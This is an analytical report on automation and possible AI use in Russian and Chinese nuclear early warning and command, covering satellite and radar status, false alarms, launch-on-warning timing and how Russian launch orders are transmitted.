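# Automation in Russian and Chinese nuclear command and early warning

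## How nuclear warning and command work, and what can be automated

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends that decision to its forces. Early warning informs the decision by using satellites and radars to detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. Russia inherited a large command and warning system from the Soviet Union, in which machines help detect attacks and send launch orders. China has long relied on a much smaller nuclear force, but it is building warning satellites and radars, as well as missiles that could launch at short notice. Russia has said that it helped with China's warning system.

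Published accounts of nuclear warning and command often don't distinguish between ordinary automation, artificial intelligence (AI) and launch by machine. Following a single warning through the system makes the three easier to tell apart.

### One warning, from sensor to missile crew

The American system is the easiest to describe because the US government publishes its doctrine and has released some internal procedures. Russian and Chinese equipment is different, and much of it is secret. But all such systems exist to give leaders timely warning of an attack and let them carry out their nuclear plans, as *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

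Within a minute or so of a missile leaving its silo, a satellite with infrared sensors detects the heat of its motor. Ground radars find the missile later, once it climbs above their horizon, and measure its path. Machines do nearly everything at this step because no person could watch the raw signal, but they make mistakes. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a US Strategic Command procedure from 2011, parts of which newer rules may have replaced. The procedure's first task is detection, or picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. According to the procedure, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero.

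The data then go to a processing centre, where computers work out where the missile came from, where it will land and how soon, and compare the results with preset thresholds. A strong enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory automatically produces an alert. In the American system, an alert needs at least two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology.

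Suppose, for illustration, that in any ten minutes the satellites have a one in 10,000 chance of reporting an attack that is not there (a false positive), and that the radars have the same chance for unrelated reasons. Both will err together in about one ten-minute period out of 100 million. But requiring both to report an attack raises the risk of missing a real one (a false negative). If each sensor would miss one attack in 100, the rule will miss about two in 100. The one in 100 million figure also holds only if the causes of error are unrelated, so a fault in software that handles both sets of data would make it wrong.

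Duty officers then assess the alert. Under the 2011 procedure, officers at the missile warning centre confer by voice with the units reporting a launch and judge whether the event is real. A unit that has sent a false report must cancel it at once. In peacetime an operator in the regional warning network has to take two separate actions to release a report, and in a crisis the site commander may cut this to one. Hayes also writes that regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because troops lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily. Strategic warning, which could lead a president to fire nuclear missiles, has to be nearly free of error. A machine can help the officers by checking each track against intelligence files and flagging probable false alarms. It could also replace them by passing on every alert above the threshold.

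If the officers judge the attack real, they alert the country's leaders. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Software in the command centres can set out the options and their likely consequences, which saves time and shapes what the leader considers.

Once the leader has decided, machines again do much of the work. Saltini and colleagues describe software that then composes an authenticated launch order. The order goes out by several routes at once so that at least one copy arrives even if an attack has destroyed part of the network. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay the message if ground stations are gone. The missile crew then checks that the order is authentic, and two people must act together to carry it out. Governments that keep a crew for this last job do so by choice, not technical necessity,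 since a remote command can start a launch sequence as well as a key can.

### Four levels of automation

The tasks in this chain fall into four levels, ordered by how much of the judgement passes from people to machines.

1. Fixed-rule signal processing: software applies rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as a heat threshold or a trajectory calculation, and hands the result to an officer.
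2. Automated transmission of orders: after a person has decided, machines compose, encrypt and deliver the order, and may confirm that it arrived.
3. Machine-learning decision aids: a decision aid is software that sorts, assesses or recommends and leaves the choice to a person. In this version the software has learned its rules from example data.
4. Launch without a human decision: the machine itself takes the step that sends missiles on their way.

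Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, traces rule-based signal processing and the automated handling of orders to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each automated parts of radar warning, missile targeting and the planning behind launch orders. Automation in warning was meant to give officials more time to think. Both governments found that the systems were prone to false alarms, and both kept people to verify the data and decide whether to launch.

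Some specialists nevertheless classify this older software as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile warning as a use of "rule-based AI". By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear command for decades. But the term now usually means systems that learn from data, above all deep learning, in which many layers of artificial neurons produce an answer that even the developers struggle to explain. Fixed rules, by contrast, always give the same output for the same input, and engineers can read and test them. Saltini considers comparisons between the two unhelpful. The difference is unusually large for nuclear warning because there have been so few real nuclear crises that developers would have to train a learning system largely on synthetic examples.

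How far machine learning has already entered nuclear command systems is less clear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think it clear that machine learning now contributes to the development and operation of many of them. They assume that it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting equipment failures, running training simulators and routine monitoring. The two accounts differ partly because Shanahan's statement covers only direct use. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the US case. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command had told Congress that AI would speed up human decisions and that the command wanted it in the nuclear systems architecture.

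Launch without a human decision doesn't require AI. Saltini and colleagues define "fail-deadly" components as ones that treat a loss of communication as a sign of attack and may set off an automated response. Engineers could build these with Cold War electronics, so a state could have reached the fourth level without reaching the third. A state with excellent machine-learning tools, meanwhile, might not use them in launch decisions.

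Russian distinguishes between automated (*avtomatizirovannaya*) and automatic (*avtomaticheskaya*) systems. In an automated system, machines do part of the work, but a person must act before the decisive step. An automatic system takes that step without a person acting. A launch system that uses machines for signal processing, order transmission and decision aids is still automated, and only the fourth level makes it automatic. A Russian commander has used the same distinction when speaking about the country's launch orders.

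The distinction identifies who acts, but not how much judgment that person exercises. An officer with two minutes and one screen may approve whatever appears on it. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to be worst under stress and time pressure. Governments broadly agree that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but Su and colleagues find that governments have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

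### Launching before impact or after it

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. The Russian term is *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, and Chinese texts call China's version "early-warning counterstrike". The alternative is retaliation after impact, in which the government waits until enemy warheads have exploded and then fires what it has left.

Launch on warning requires every step from detection to launch to be finished before the incoming missiles arrive. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take far less. In that time, one sensor must detect the attack and a second confirm it, officers must assess the warning, leaders must discuss it, and the order must be sent to the crew, who then follow their own procedure. This can leave a few minutes for the decision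 itself. Automation is attractive mainly because saving time on the other steps gives leaders more time to think.

The sensors have to be trustworthy because nobody can call a ballistic missile back. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, an episode Su and colleagues cite as a warning about immature systems. A false alarm of that kind does far less harm if a state waits for impact before retaliating, because no explosions follow and its leaders have no reason to fire. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which the United States also operates, can then confirm whether an attack has happened. But waiting requires enough missiles, leaders and communications to survive an attack.

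That ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. States usually secure it with submarines, which are hard to find. A government can wait out an ambiguous warning if it is confident of its second strike, but has a reason to launch early if it fears losing its missiles on the ground. Saltini expects new technology to add to that fear, as do Su and colleagues. If a rival's AI could locate a state's submarines and mobile launchers, that state would find launch on warning more attractive.

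Analysts do not always use "second strike" strictly. Kristensen and Korda suggest that if China placed some warheads on missiles once it had a working early-warning system, it would do so to strengthen its second-strike capability. But a country that launches its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive has not yet absorbed a strike. Its launch resembles a true second strike in that the other side fired first, or appeared to.

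The same ambiguity affects no first use, China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. China has also promised not to use them against states that have none or in nuclear-weapon-free zones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, which adds that some experts now doubt the commitment. Russia makes no such pledge, and its published policy allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks. Launch on warning is compatible with no first use only if the sensors have correctly detected an enemy launch. A state that launches on a false warning breaks its pledge while believing that it is retaliating.

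### The two arsenals

Russia's force is about seven times the size of China's, and far more of it is ready to fire. The figures below come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

| Estimated warheads, early 2026 | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| On missiles or at bomber bases | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
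| In storage for military use | 2,604 | about 586 |
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | none counted |
| Total | 5,420 | 620 |

Russia keeps warheads on its silo and submarine missiles, which can launch within minutes. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. An estimated 34 are on launchers, a figure based partly on private remarks by US officials. Russia could therefore launch a large force on warning today, while China could launch only a small number of weapons unless it first moved warheads out of storage, which takes time and which other states might notice. This could change quickly because China already has about 475 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, more than either Russia or the United States, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate.

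These numbers are less certain than they look, because the same small group of researchers, led by Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, writes the Russian count, the Chinese count and the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Agreement among the three is therefore not independent confirmation. The Russian count can at least be checked against a figure from US Strategic Command, which in March 2026 put the arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads. That was the first such American figure in more than three decades, and the researchers raised their own estimate partly in response. But Russia stopped sharing treaty data on its forces in 2023, the treaty expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues expect to become less confident in their estimates. They are even less confident in what anyone can say about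 China.

Satellite pictures show radars and the silos, submarines and storage sites that go with warheads, but not the software behind a radar or the procedure that determines whether an officer has to act before missiles are launched. Outsiders have to rely on official statements, technical writing, leaks and inference for those. Kristensen and colleagues caution that reports on Russian forces tend to cite one another until a claim seems better founded than it is, and a claim about software is harder to check than a count of silos. The questions for Russia and China are therefore which of the four levels each has reached and how anyone outside would know.

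## Russia's warning satellites and radars

Russia's missile attack warning system, known by its Russian initials SPRN, consists of satellites that detect launches, radars that track warheads, and command posts that combine their data. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, traces it to August 1970, when the Soviet Union put two radars into service near Murmansk and Riga, with a command post near Moscow. The Soviet Union added satellites to the system later.

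In a statement marking the annual Space Forces Day on 4 October 2026, the Russian defence ministry said its Space Forces were operating "a system for orbital and radar monitoring of missile-threat directions", according to the state news outlet Sputnik's *Russian Aerospace Forces Create Global Space Control System* (2026). The statement did not include the number of satellites or radars. More detailed public information comes mostly from outsiders who track satellites and study pictures of radar sites. One of them, Pavel Podvig, published *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) and has since posted updates on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

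### Six Tundra satellites, of which one to four may work

Russia's current warning satellites are called Tundra. They belong to a larger system called EKS or Kupol (Russian for "dome"), which also includes ground stations and a planned second group of satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. In *EKS*, Hendrickx found no public name for the geostationary satellites. All six EKS satellites launched so far are Tundras.

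A Tundra satellite follows an elongated orbit. The orbit of Cosmos-2518, for instance, ranged from about 900 km to more than 39,000 km above the ground and was tilted 63 degrees to the equator. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so it spends most of each 12-hour circuit high above the northern hemisphere, where the American missile fields are. It then passes quickly over the southern hemisphere, where it can't observe them, so continuous coverage requires several satellites. According to *Early warning*, Podvig's standing page on the system, four could probably cover all likely launch areas without a break. Reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

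RussianSpaceWeb and the *Blog archive* on Podvig's site give the launch dates, which nobody disputes. The satellites' condition is harder to establish, and assessments of it changed three times between March 2025 and January 2026.

| Satellite | Launch | Podvig, March 2025 | Podvig, December 2025 | Other trackers, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2510 | 17 November 2015 | not working | not working | off station |
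| Cosmos-2518 | 25 May 2017 | not working | not working | off station |
| Cosmos-2541 | 26 September 2019 | working | apparently failed | holding position |
| Cosmos-2546 | 22 May 2020 | stopped in late 2024 | not working | holding position |
| Cosmos-2552 | 25 November 2021 | working | possibly working | holding position |
| Cosmos-2563 | 2 November 2022 | working | apparently failed | holding position |

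Podvig counted four working Tundra satellites in January 2024. He later judged that Cosmos-2546 had stopped operating that autumn, and thought the remaining three might not give very reliable coverage (*Space segment of Russia's early-warning system*, 2025). By the end of 2025, he saw signs of only one working satellite, Cosmos-2552. According to *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), Cosmos-2541 had made its last orbit correction in March and Cosmos-2563 in July. Cosmos-2552 also seemed to have missed a correction due in November.

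Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet, took the story from The Moscow Times and reported that Russia had lost two satellites almost simultaneously. Both reports relied on a single post by Podvig, which he partly withdrew within days.

Podvig changed his mind because he reconsidered his method for judging whether a satellite still works. Russia rarely announces that a satellite has stopped working, so outsiders rely on indirect signs, according to a report by Sweden's defence research institute, FOI, that Militarnyi's *Russia's Space Reconnaissance Capabilities* summarises. Podvig had been using the number of revolutions a satellite makes each day, which changes if nobody corrects the orbit. This was a good test for the older Oko satellites, which had to keep precise positions to detect a rising missile against the black background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently detect a missile against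 the Earth below, so their operators can let them drift further before correcting their orbits.

Two other trackers looked at where each satellite reaches the highest point of its orbit. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogues spacecraft, found that this point had barely moved for the four newest satellites but had clearly drifted for the two oldest. Scott Tilley, who monitors satellites by radio, noticed that all four of the newest had begun shifting west around September 2025. Because they had started together, he interpreted this as a planned move to positions that are easier to hold. He also detected radio activity consistent with their earlier operations. In *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), Podvig called these arguments fairly convincing but still thought that a healthy satellite of this kind would make regular manoeuvres.

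McDowell's and Tilley's evidence makes it more likely that four satellites are working than only one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a satellite with a broken infrared sensor could still hold its position and transmit normally, and nobody outside Russia would know. Podvig expected the satellites' status to become clear within a few months, but his archive lists no later post about them. Even if all four work, Russia has fewer than half the satellites it planned, and the oldest of the four has been in orbit for seven years.

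### The gap of 2015

Russia has been without warning satellites before. In June 2014, The Moscow Times' *Russia Blinded by Loss of Missile Detection Satellite* relayed a report in the newspaper Kommersant that the military had lost contact with Cosmos-2479, its only warning satellite in geostationary orbit. Russia had launched it in March 2012 and expected it to last five to seven years. It began malfunctioning soon after it came online and remained partly functional only until April 2014.

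Two older satellites were still working at the end of 2014, so "blinded" was premature, although Ryabikhin writes that they gave coverage for only a few hours a day and were near the end of their lives. Podvig reported in February 2015 that Russia had lost all its warning satellites. Russia launched the first Tundra satellite that November, so the gap lasted at least nine months. In practice it was longer, because a single satellite on a 12-hour orbit can't keep continuous watch, and Russia didn't launch the second until May 2017.

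Russia still had its radars throughout, and four of them had begun combat duty in 2014.

### The Voronezh radars and the command posts

The radars were in better shape because Russia had spent a decade replacing them. When the Soviet Union broke up, several of its warning radars were left in other countries. In January 2008, Russia ended an agreement to receive data from the sites in Ukraine, calling them unreliable (Liang 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). It suspended operations at Gabala in Azerbaijan in 2012, and the radar at Balkhash in Kazakhstan shut down in 2020. Podvig lists only one radar abroad as still working, at Baranovichi in Belarus.

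The replacement is a family of radars called Voronezh, which builders assemble largely from factory-made parts. Russia started the programme in 2005, and the first one entered service at Lekhtusi, near St Petersburg, according to CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Podvig's list for 2026 has 11 Voronezh radars in operation at eight sites:

- Lekhtusi, Kaliningrad and Vorkuta in the west and north
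- Armavir and Orsk in the south
- Barnaul, Yeniseysk and Mishelevka in Siberia

The list also has four Soviet-era radars in service, including the one in Belarus. Some entries are uncertain. In *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), Podvig notes that the latest public image of the new Voronezh at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, dates from 2021 and shows a largely finished building. He can't tell whether the old radar beside it still operates.

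Satellite data have gone to two control centres, one at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, and the other near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East. The centres process the data and pass the results to the command centre at Solnechnogorsk, north-west of Moscow. The warning system also exchanges data with Russia's missile defence and space surveillance networks. Ryabikhin says the catalogue of known objects in orbit lowers the number of false alarms, presumably because software can use it to recognise a detected object as a satellite or debris rather than a missile.

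### What a satellite adds, in minutes

How much later a radar detects a missile than a satellite does depends on the radar's horizon. The greatest distance along the ground at which a radar can detect a warhead is

d = R·arccos(R/(R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and h is the warhead's height. For a warhead 1,200 km up, R/(R + h) is 6,371/7,571, or 0.8415. The arccosine of that is 0.571 radians, and multiplying by R gives about 3,600 km.

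A missile that flies 10,000 km to Moscow in 30 minutes would reach its greatest height, 1,200 km, halfway through the flight, 5,000 km from the city. The radar at Olenegorsk is about 1,400 km from Moscow, so if the missile came over the Arctic from that direction, it would then be 3,600 km from the radar and just clearing the horizon. The radar would detect it at that point, 15 minutes before impact. A satellite that detected the launch after two minutes would give 28 minutes of warning, 13 more than the radar. A radar in Moscow itself would give only about ten minutes, because the warhead would already be descending and would not clear the horizon until then.

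CSIS gives the Voronezh radar a range of 6,000 km, but a warhead 1,200 km up is below the horizon beyond a straight-line distance of about 4,100 km, so a more powerful radar would not detect it any farther away.

Ryabikhin puts the satellites' advantage much lower, at about a minute. That fits a missile launched from a submarine close to Russia, but it can't be right for one launched from the American interior. A missile launched 1,000 km from the radar has to climb only about 80 km to clear the horizon, which it does in the first couple of minutes. Satellites therefore add the most warning time against land-based missiles and much less against a nearby submarine launch, the attack that gives the shortest notice.

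In the example of the 30-minute flight, if assessing the warning, sending the order and launching took ten minutes in all, Russia's leaders would have 18 minutes to decide with a working satellite and five without one. A rule like the American one, which requires two kinds of sensor to agree, would reduce that gain, since the radar could not confirm the attack before minute 15. But by then the officers would have had 13 minutes to check the first report and contact the leaders.

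Analysts disagree about how dangerous the loss of satellites would be. Podvig thinks it would not necessarily be cause for alarm, because Russia relies on its satellites less than the United States relies on its own. Theodore Postol, an American physicist, told an interviewer in Štandard's *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead* that Russian leaders who depended on radar would face extreme time pressure, which could significantly raise the chance of a catastrophic accident. He thinks everyone would be safer if Russia had good satellites. In a set of slides on the system's weaknesses, Postol (2022) adds that a nuclear explosion high above a radar can blind it, because X-rays from the explosion would ionise the air 60 to 80 km up and that layer would absorb the radar's signal.

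How much this matters depends largely on whether Russia would launch before impact. If its leaders plan to wait for the first explosions, losing 13 minutes of warning makes little difference. Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. But if Russia's leaders want to keep the option of launching earlier, Postol's worry is more serious.

### Drone attacks on the radars

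In May 2024 Ukraine attacked two of the Voronezh sites with drones. The first was Armavir, in southern Russia, which has two radars. Liang dates the attack to 22 May, while Podvig and RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* give 23 May. A satellite image from 23 May shows debris around one of the two radar buildings, so Liang counts at least one damaged radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) reports that ground photographs show severe damage to both buildings. Podvig, writing in August 2026, also thinks the attack damaged both.

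The second target, on 26 May, was the radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. UNN's *Attack on Russian radar almost two thousand kilometers from the border* reported that an image from the next day shows dark spots at the site, which journalists took for traces of a fire. Liang found no visible damage to the radar itself, and Podvig considers the question open.

Nobody outside Russia seems to know whether Armavir has worked since the drone attack. Podvig's standing list marks both of its radars as operational, but he wrote in an August 2026 update that it is not known whether they have resumed operation. The update is the better guide because it deals with the attack directly. Satellite pictures of new building work would not settle the question, because builders would have been due at the site even without the attack. In 2021 the contractor Vympel announced an order to modernise Armavir and two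 other Voronezh sites between 2025 and 2028, according to Altair's *Plan modernizacji Woroneży* (2021). The work is meant to make the radars harder to jam and to change their power supply.

Anonymous Ukrainian officials justified the attacks by saying that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, tested this claim using the same geometry as in the example above. He found that the Armavir radars could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea, and could detect drones or aircraft only in unlikely cases. He thought it even less plausible that the Orsk radar, which covers the Middle East and western China, played a meaningful role. Ryabikhin correctly describes Russia's warning radars as line-of-sight. The War Zone calls the Armavir radars "over-the-horizon", which would weaken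 Acton's argument if it were true.

The US government agreed that the sites had not supported Russia's war and told Ukraine it was concerned. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response". The War Zone pointed out that Russia's 2020 nuclear deterrence policy allowed the use of nuclear weapons after an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond.

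The damaged radar at Armavir faces south-west, towards the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, so it matters mainly for missiles launched from submarines or by other states. American land-based missiles would fly over the Arctic, outside its coverage. The War Zone also raised the possible loss of overlapping coverage, which helps officers recognise a false alarm. This is a greater concern if the satellites are failing too, because an alert from the south might then come from a single sensor, with no second one to check it against.

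### What the machines do and what the officers do

Detection and tracking are automated, as is much of the warning process that follows. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet Air Force and later worked at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, lists "maximum automation" in generating warning messages among the system's design principles. The planners of the Oko satellites first intended to add a visual channel so that an operator could evaluate the situation alongside the software, but they later dropped it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals write the algorithm and keep testing and improving it, while an operator has less training and is subject to emotion.

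According to Ryabikhin, the software assigns each warning a threat level and raises that level without anyone's approval. The operator then reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should not be passed on. If Ryabikhin is right, the warning message is automatic in the strict sense, because no person has to release it. In the American regional warning network, under the 2011 procedure that Hayes examined, an operator had to release each report.

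On 13 January 1978, human error caused a false alarm in the Soviet warning system. Staff at the warning site near Irkutsk ran a missile-strike simulator while preparing for a visit by a senior Communist Party official. The equipment transmitted the simulated attack as real, and the command post received a warning that a Chinese missile was attacking the Soviet Union, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a chronology on GlobalSecurity.org. Satellite errors caused the better-known false alarm of 1983.

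Russian officials stress the human role at the end of the warning process. The fullest survey of Russian official and military writing on the subject is the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). It quotes Sergey Suchkov, head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, on a North Korean missile launch in March 2022. According to Suchkov, radars and command posts detected the missile automatically, but personnel carried out a comprehensive analysis of its flight and then made the final decision on whether the launch was valid.

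Suchkov's account is compatible with Ryabikhin's, because the software can issue a warning before the officers judge it. It is also the only specific, recent account by a Russian commander of how software and officers divide the work. But it concerns one missile that was not heading for Russia, so the officers could take their time. Their analysis might be far less thorough if the screen showed 200 missiles and leaders had five minutes.

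Yury Anoshko, who heads a company that designs warning radars, wants stricter limits on AI, according to the same survey. He accepts that AI can do calculations and diagnose faults in a radar station, but insists that people must make any decision based on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He cites the film *Terminator* as a warning. Moscow's missile defence already works roughly this way. Its Don-2N radar can track more than 100 complex targets automatically, but an operator has to press the button that launches the interceptors.

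Anoshko and the designers of Oko disagree about whether the software or the officer is more likely to fail. The designers' concern about officers under stress was reasonable, but their argument assumes that engineers can anticipate the conditions in which the software will run. Ryabikhin, who reports the argument with some sympathy, concedes that they can't. Natural events, provocations and operators' mistakes are too varied for an algorithm to cover them all. He mentions that the sun's behaviour caused problems for the system's software for some time.

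Keeping an officer in place is not enough by itself either. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig describes how a faulty 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into messages between American command centres. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Duty officers ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The data they received directly from the satellites and radars showed no attack, and the main warning centre had detected nothing, but the alert still lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the same fault produced another false attack and the crews ran to their aircraft again, although by then everyone knew that the system was generating errors.

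Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions of its designers matter more. Officers whose procedures presume that an attack may come at any minute will tend to believe what the screen shows. He adds that the problem would be worse if an AI system had produced the display, because calling the main centre would not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

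No public source shows that machine learning is in service in Russia's warning system. Engineers wrote the algorithms that Ryabikhin describes from models of how an enemy might attack, which puts them at the level of fixed-rule signal processing. Anoshko's remark about fault diagnosis comes closest to evidence of machine learning, but it doesn't establish that any such tool is in use. Russian military authors have proposed neural networks for radar signals in journals, but these proposals don't show that a working system exists. Outsiders might not notice if Russia began using machine learning. Saltini found little public information about AI in the nuclear systems of any major nuclear power except the United States, and Russia plans to modernise its warning command posts with what Ryabikhin calls only "new information technologies".

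## How Russia sends launch orders to its missiles

If the warning officers judge an attack real, Russia's leaders must decide whether to fire. The combat control system is the equipment and procedures that carry their launch orders to missile units across the country. Russian officials have talked about this system fairly often since 2011, usually to announce new equipment, but they have said much less about who has to act before a missile leaves its silo.

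### From the briefcase to the missile crew

Ryabikhin's 2019 account is the fullest recent one. Older details come from people who worked in the Soviet system and from Western researchers who talked to them in the early 1990s, when officers could speak unusually freely. Russia has since replaced much of the equipment they described.

Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each hold a portable terminal used to start the launch process. The terminal, called Cheget but better known as the nuclear briefcase, dates from the early 1980s and is part of Kazbek, the automated command system for all of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. A Cheget sends a code to the command posts of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. The code permits the command posts to use nuclear weapons, but the Cheget doesn't launch them itself.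 Ryabikhin writes that the permission takes effect only when the code has arrived from at least two of the three terminals.

Under that rule, unlike in the United States, nobody can release the weapons alone, and if one holder dies, the other two can still act. Read literally, the rule would also let the minister and the general give permission without the president, although Russian policy reserves the decision for the president. It is unclear from public sources whether the equipment enforces that policy.

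The General Staff turns the permission into an order. Since December 2014 it has worked from the National Defence Command and Control Centre, where one of three control centres manages the use of nuclear weapons once the leadership has decided. It is unclear how much the General Staff depends on that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an old, undated page, says that the military holds the unlock and launch codes and that the General Staff could start a missile attack with or without permission from political leaders. That doesn't necessarily contradict Ryabikhin, because officers may be physically able to launch without permission even if the rules forbid it. The page describes Russia in the years after the Soviet collapse, and the arrangement may have changed since then.

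The same page gives the only public figure for how long the first step takes. It describes a system ready to obtain permission within ten minutes from the president, the defence minister "or" the chief of the General Staff. The "or" suggests that one of them would be enough, which conflicts with the two-terminal rule. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, Russia would have 28 minutes of warning with a working satellite and 15 with radar alone. If permission took ten minutes and the other steps took another ten, Russia could launch before impact with the satellite warning but not with radar alone, so sending orders faster matters most when the satellites are failing.

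The order to the land-based missiles goes through the central command post of the Strategic Missile Forces, in a bunker 30 metres under Vlasikha, a small town near Moscow. Four identical shifts staff it around the clock. According to Ryabikhin, it is in constant contact with combat posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty. Below it in the chain of command are three missile armies, their 12 divisions and the regiments that operate the launchers. This stage is mostly automated, with equipment sending the order over several channels and collecting reports from the units.

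Public sources describe the last step in the least detail. The Federation of American Scientists describes two launch methods. In the first, which follows the American pattern, the codes go to the crews, who launch the missiles. In the second, the General Staff launches land-based missiles by remote control, bypassing the crews. This is plausible for silos, because in the 1980s the Soviet Union built Signal-A, a version of the combat control system that could deliver launch orders to individual silos. Official statements about newer equipment leave open whether a crew must confirm such an order and whether it could stop one. Even less is public about how orders reach Russia's submarines and bombers.

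### The fourth generation and the fifth

Officials give each version of the combat control system a generation number. Around 2008 Nikolai Solovtsov, then commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, described a third generation that could send launch orders, monitor individual missiles and change their targets. It had backup relay, radio and satellite channels and could deliver an order directly to a silo. Of these features, only the ability to change targets flexibly seems to have been new.

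The fourth generation followed within about three years. Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* reported in April 2011 that Russia had begun to introduce it. Brahmand's *Russia's SMF to receive 4G control systems*, however, quoted a later date from Sergei Karakayev, who took command of the Strategic Missile Forces in 2010. He said that command posts, silos and road-mobile launchers would receive the system "next year". According to the military news site DefenceTalk, he also told the newspaper Izvestia that each system would have "guaranteed triple communications redundancy" and that communications mattered more as the launch systems aged.

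Most units received the fourth generation together with a new missile, the Yars, which carries several warheads and sits either in a silo or on a heavy truck. TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces upgrade combat control systems* (2014) described this as under way in January 2014. In Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015), a defence ministry spokesman said that modernisation had begun in the re-equipped units. The main benefit he described was that orders would reach the trucks over longer distances and with a higher probability, so commanders could send them farther from base and choose from more patrol routes. This would make the trucks harder for an enemy to find and give Russia less reason to launch their missiles early.

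By then the ministry was already promising a fifth-generation system. In September 2013 it announced that the missile forces would use the system from 2016, according to SatNews' *Russia—New Command System To Be In Place By 2016* (2013). It repeated that date in 2014 and 2015. The ministry said the system would send orders digitally over wire, radio and satellite links. Orders would go directly to the launchers, bypassing the command posts in between, even amid nuclear explosions and jamming. The system would also let commanders retarget missiles quickly and would handle routine administration.

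Ryabikhin writes that the new system can provide "inflight targeting" for the Topol-M, Yars and Bulava missiles, though not for the older R-36 and UR-100. The phrase is probably a translation error. The ministry mentioned only redirecting missiles promptly, which is consistent with changing targets before launch, and a warhead on a ballistic path can't switch to a new target after its rocket has burned out.

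In March 2016, factories were still testing the system, which had been promised for that year. Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016) reported that it used only Russian electronic components and that its first elements would go to modernised control centres and to missiles still under development. There is little public evidence of what happened next. Three years later, Ryabikhin mentioned only that Russia had scheduled the first elements for after 2016. In December 2023, according to TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions*, Karakayev said that the control system "consistently demonstrates its reliability", a description that could apply to any generation of the system.

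In November 2024, he said that Russia had introduced "fifth-generation" systems, according to TASS's *Work continues on placing the Sarmat missile complex on combat duty*, but he meant the Yars and Avangard missiles, whose generations are numbered separately. TASS's report on an interview with him a year later, *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025), was about drones.

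The fifth generation may have arrived without an announcement, or only in parts. Delays to new missiles could also have held it back. The Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile, was under development in 2016. Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that it would soon be on combat duty, but a series of tests failed in 2024. In May 2026 Karakayev reported a successful test and Putin promised deployment by the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Russia says Sarmat missile system successfully tested* (2026). The share of modern weapons in the missile forces rose from 88 to 90 per cent in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so some units still have missiles that can't use all the new functions.

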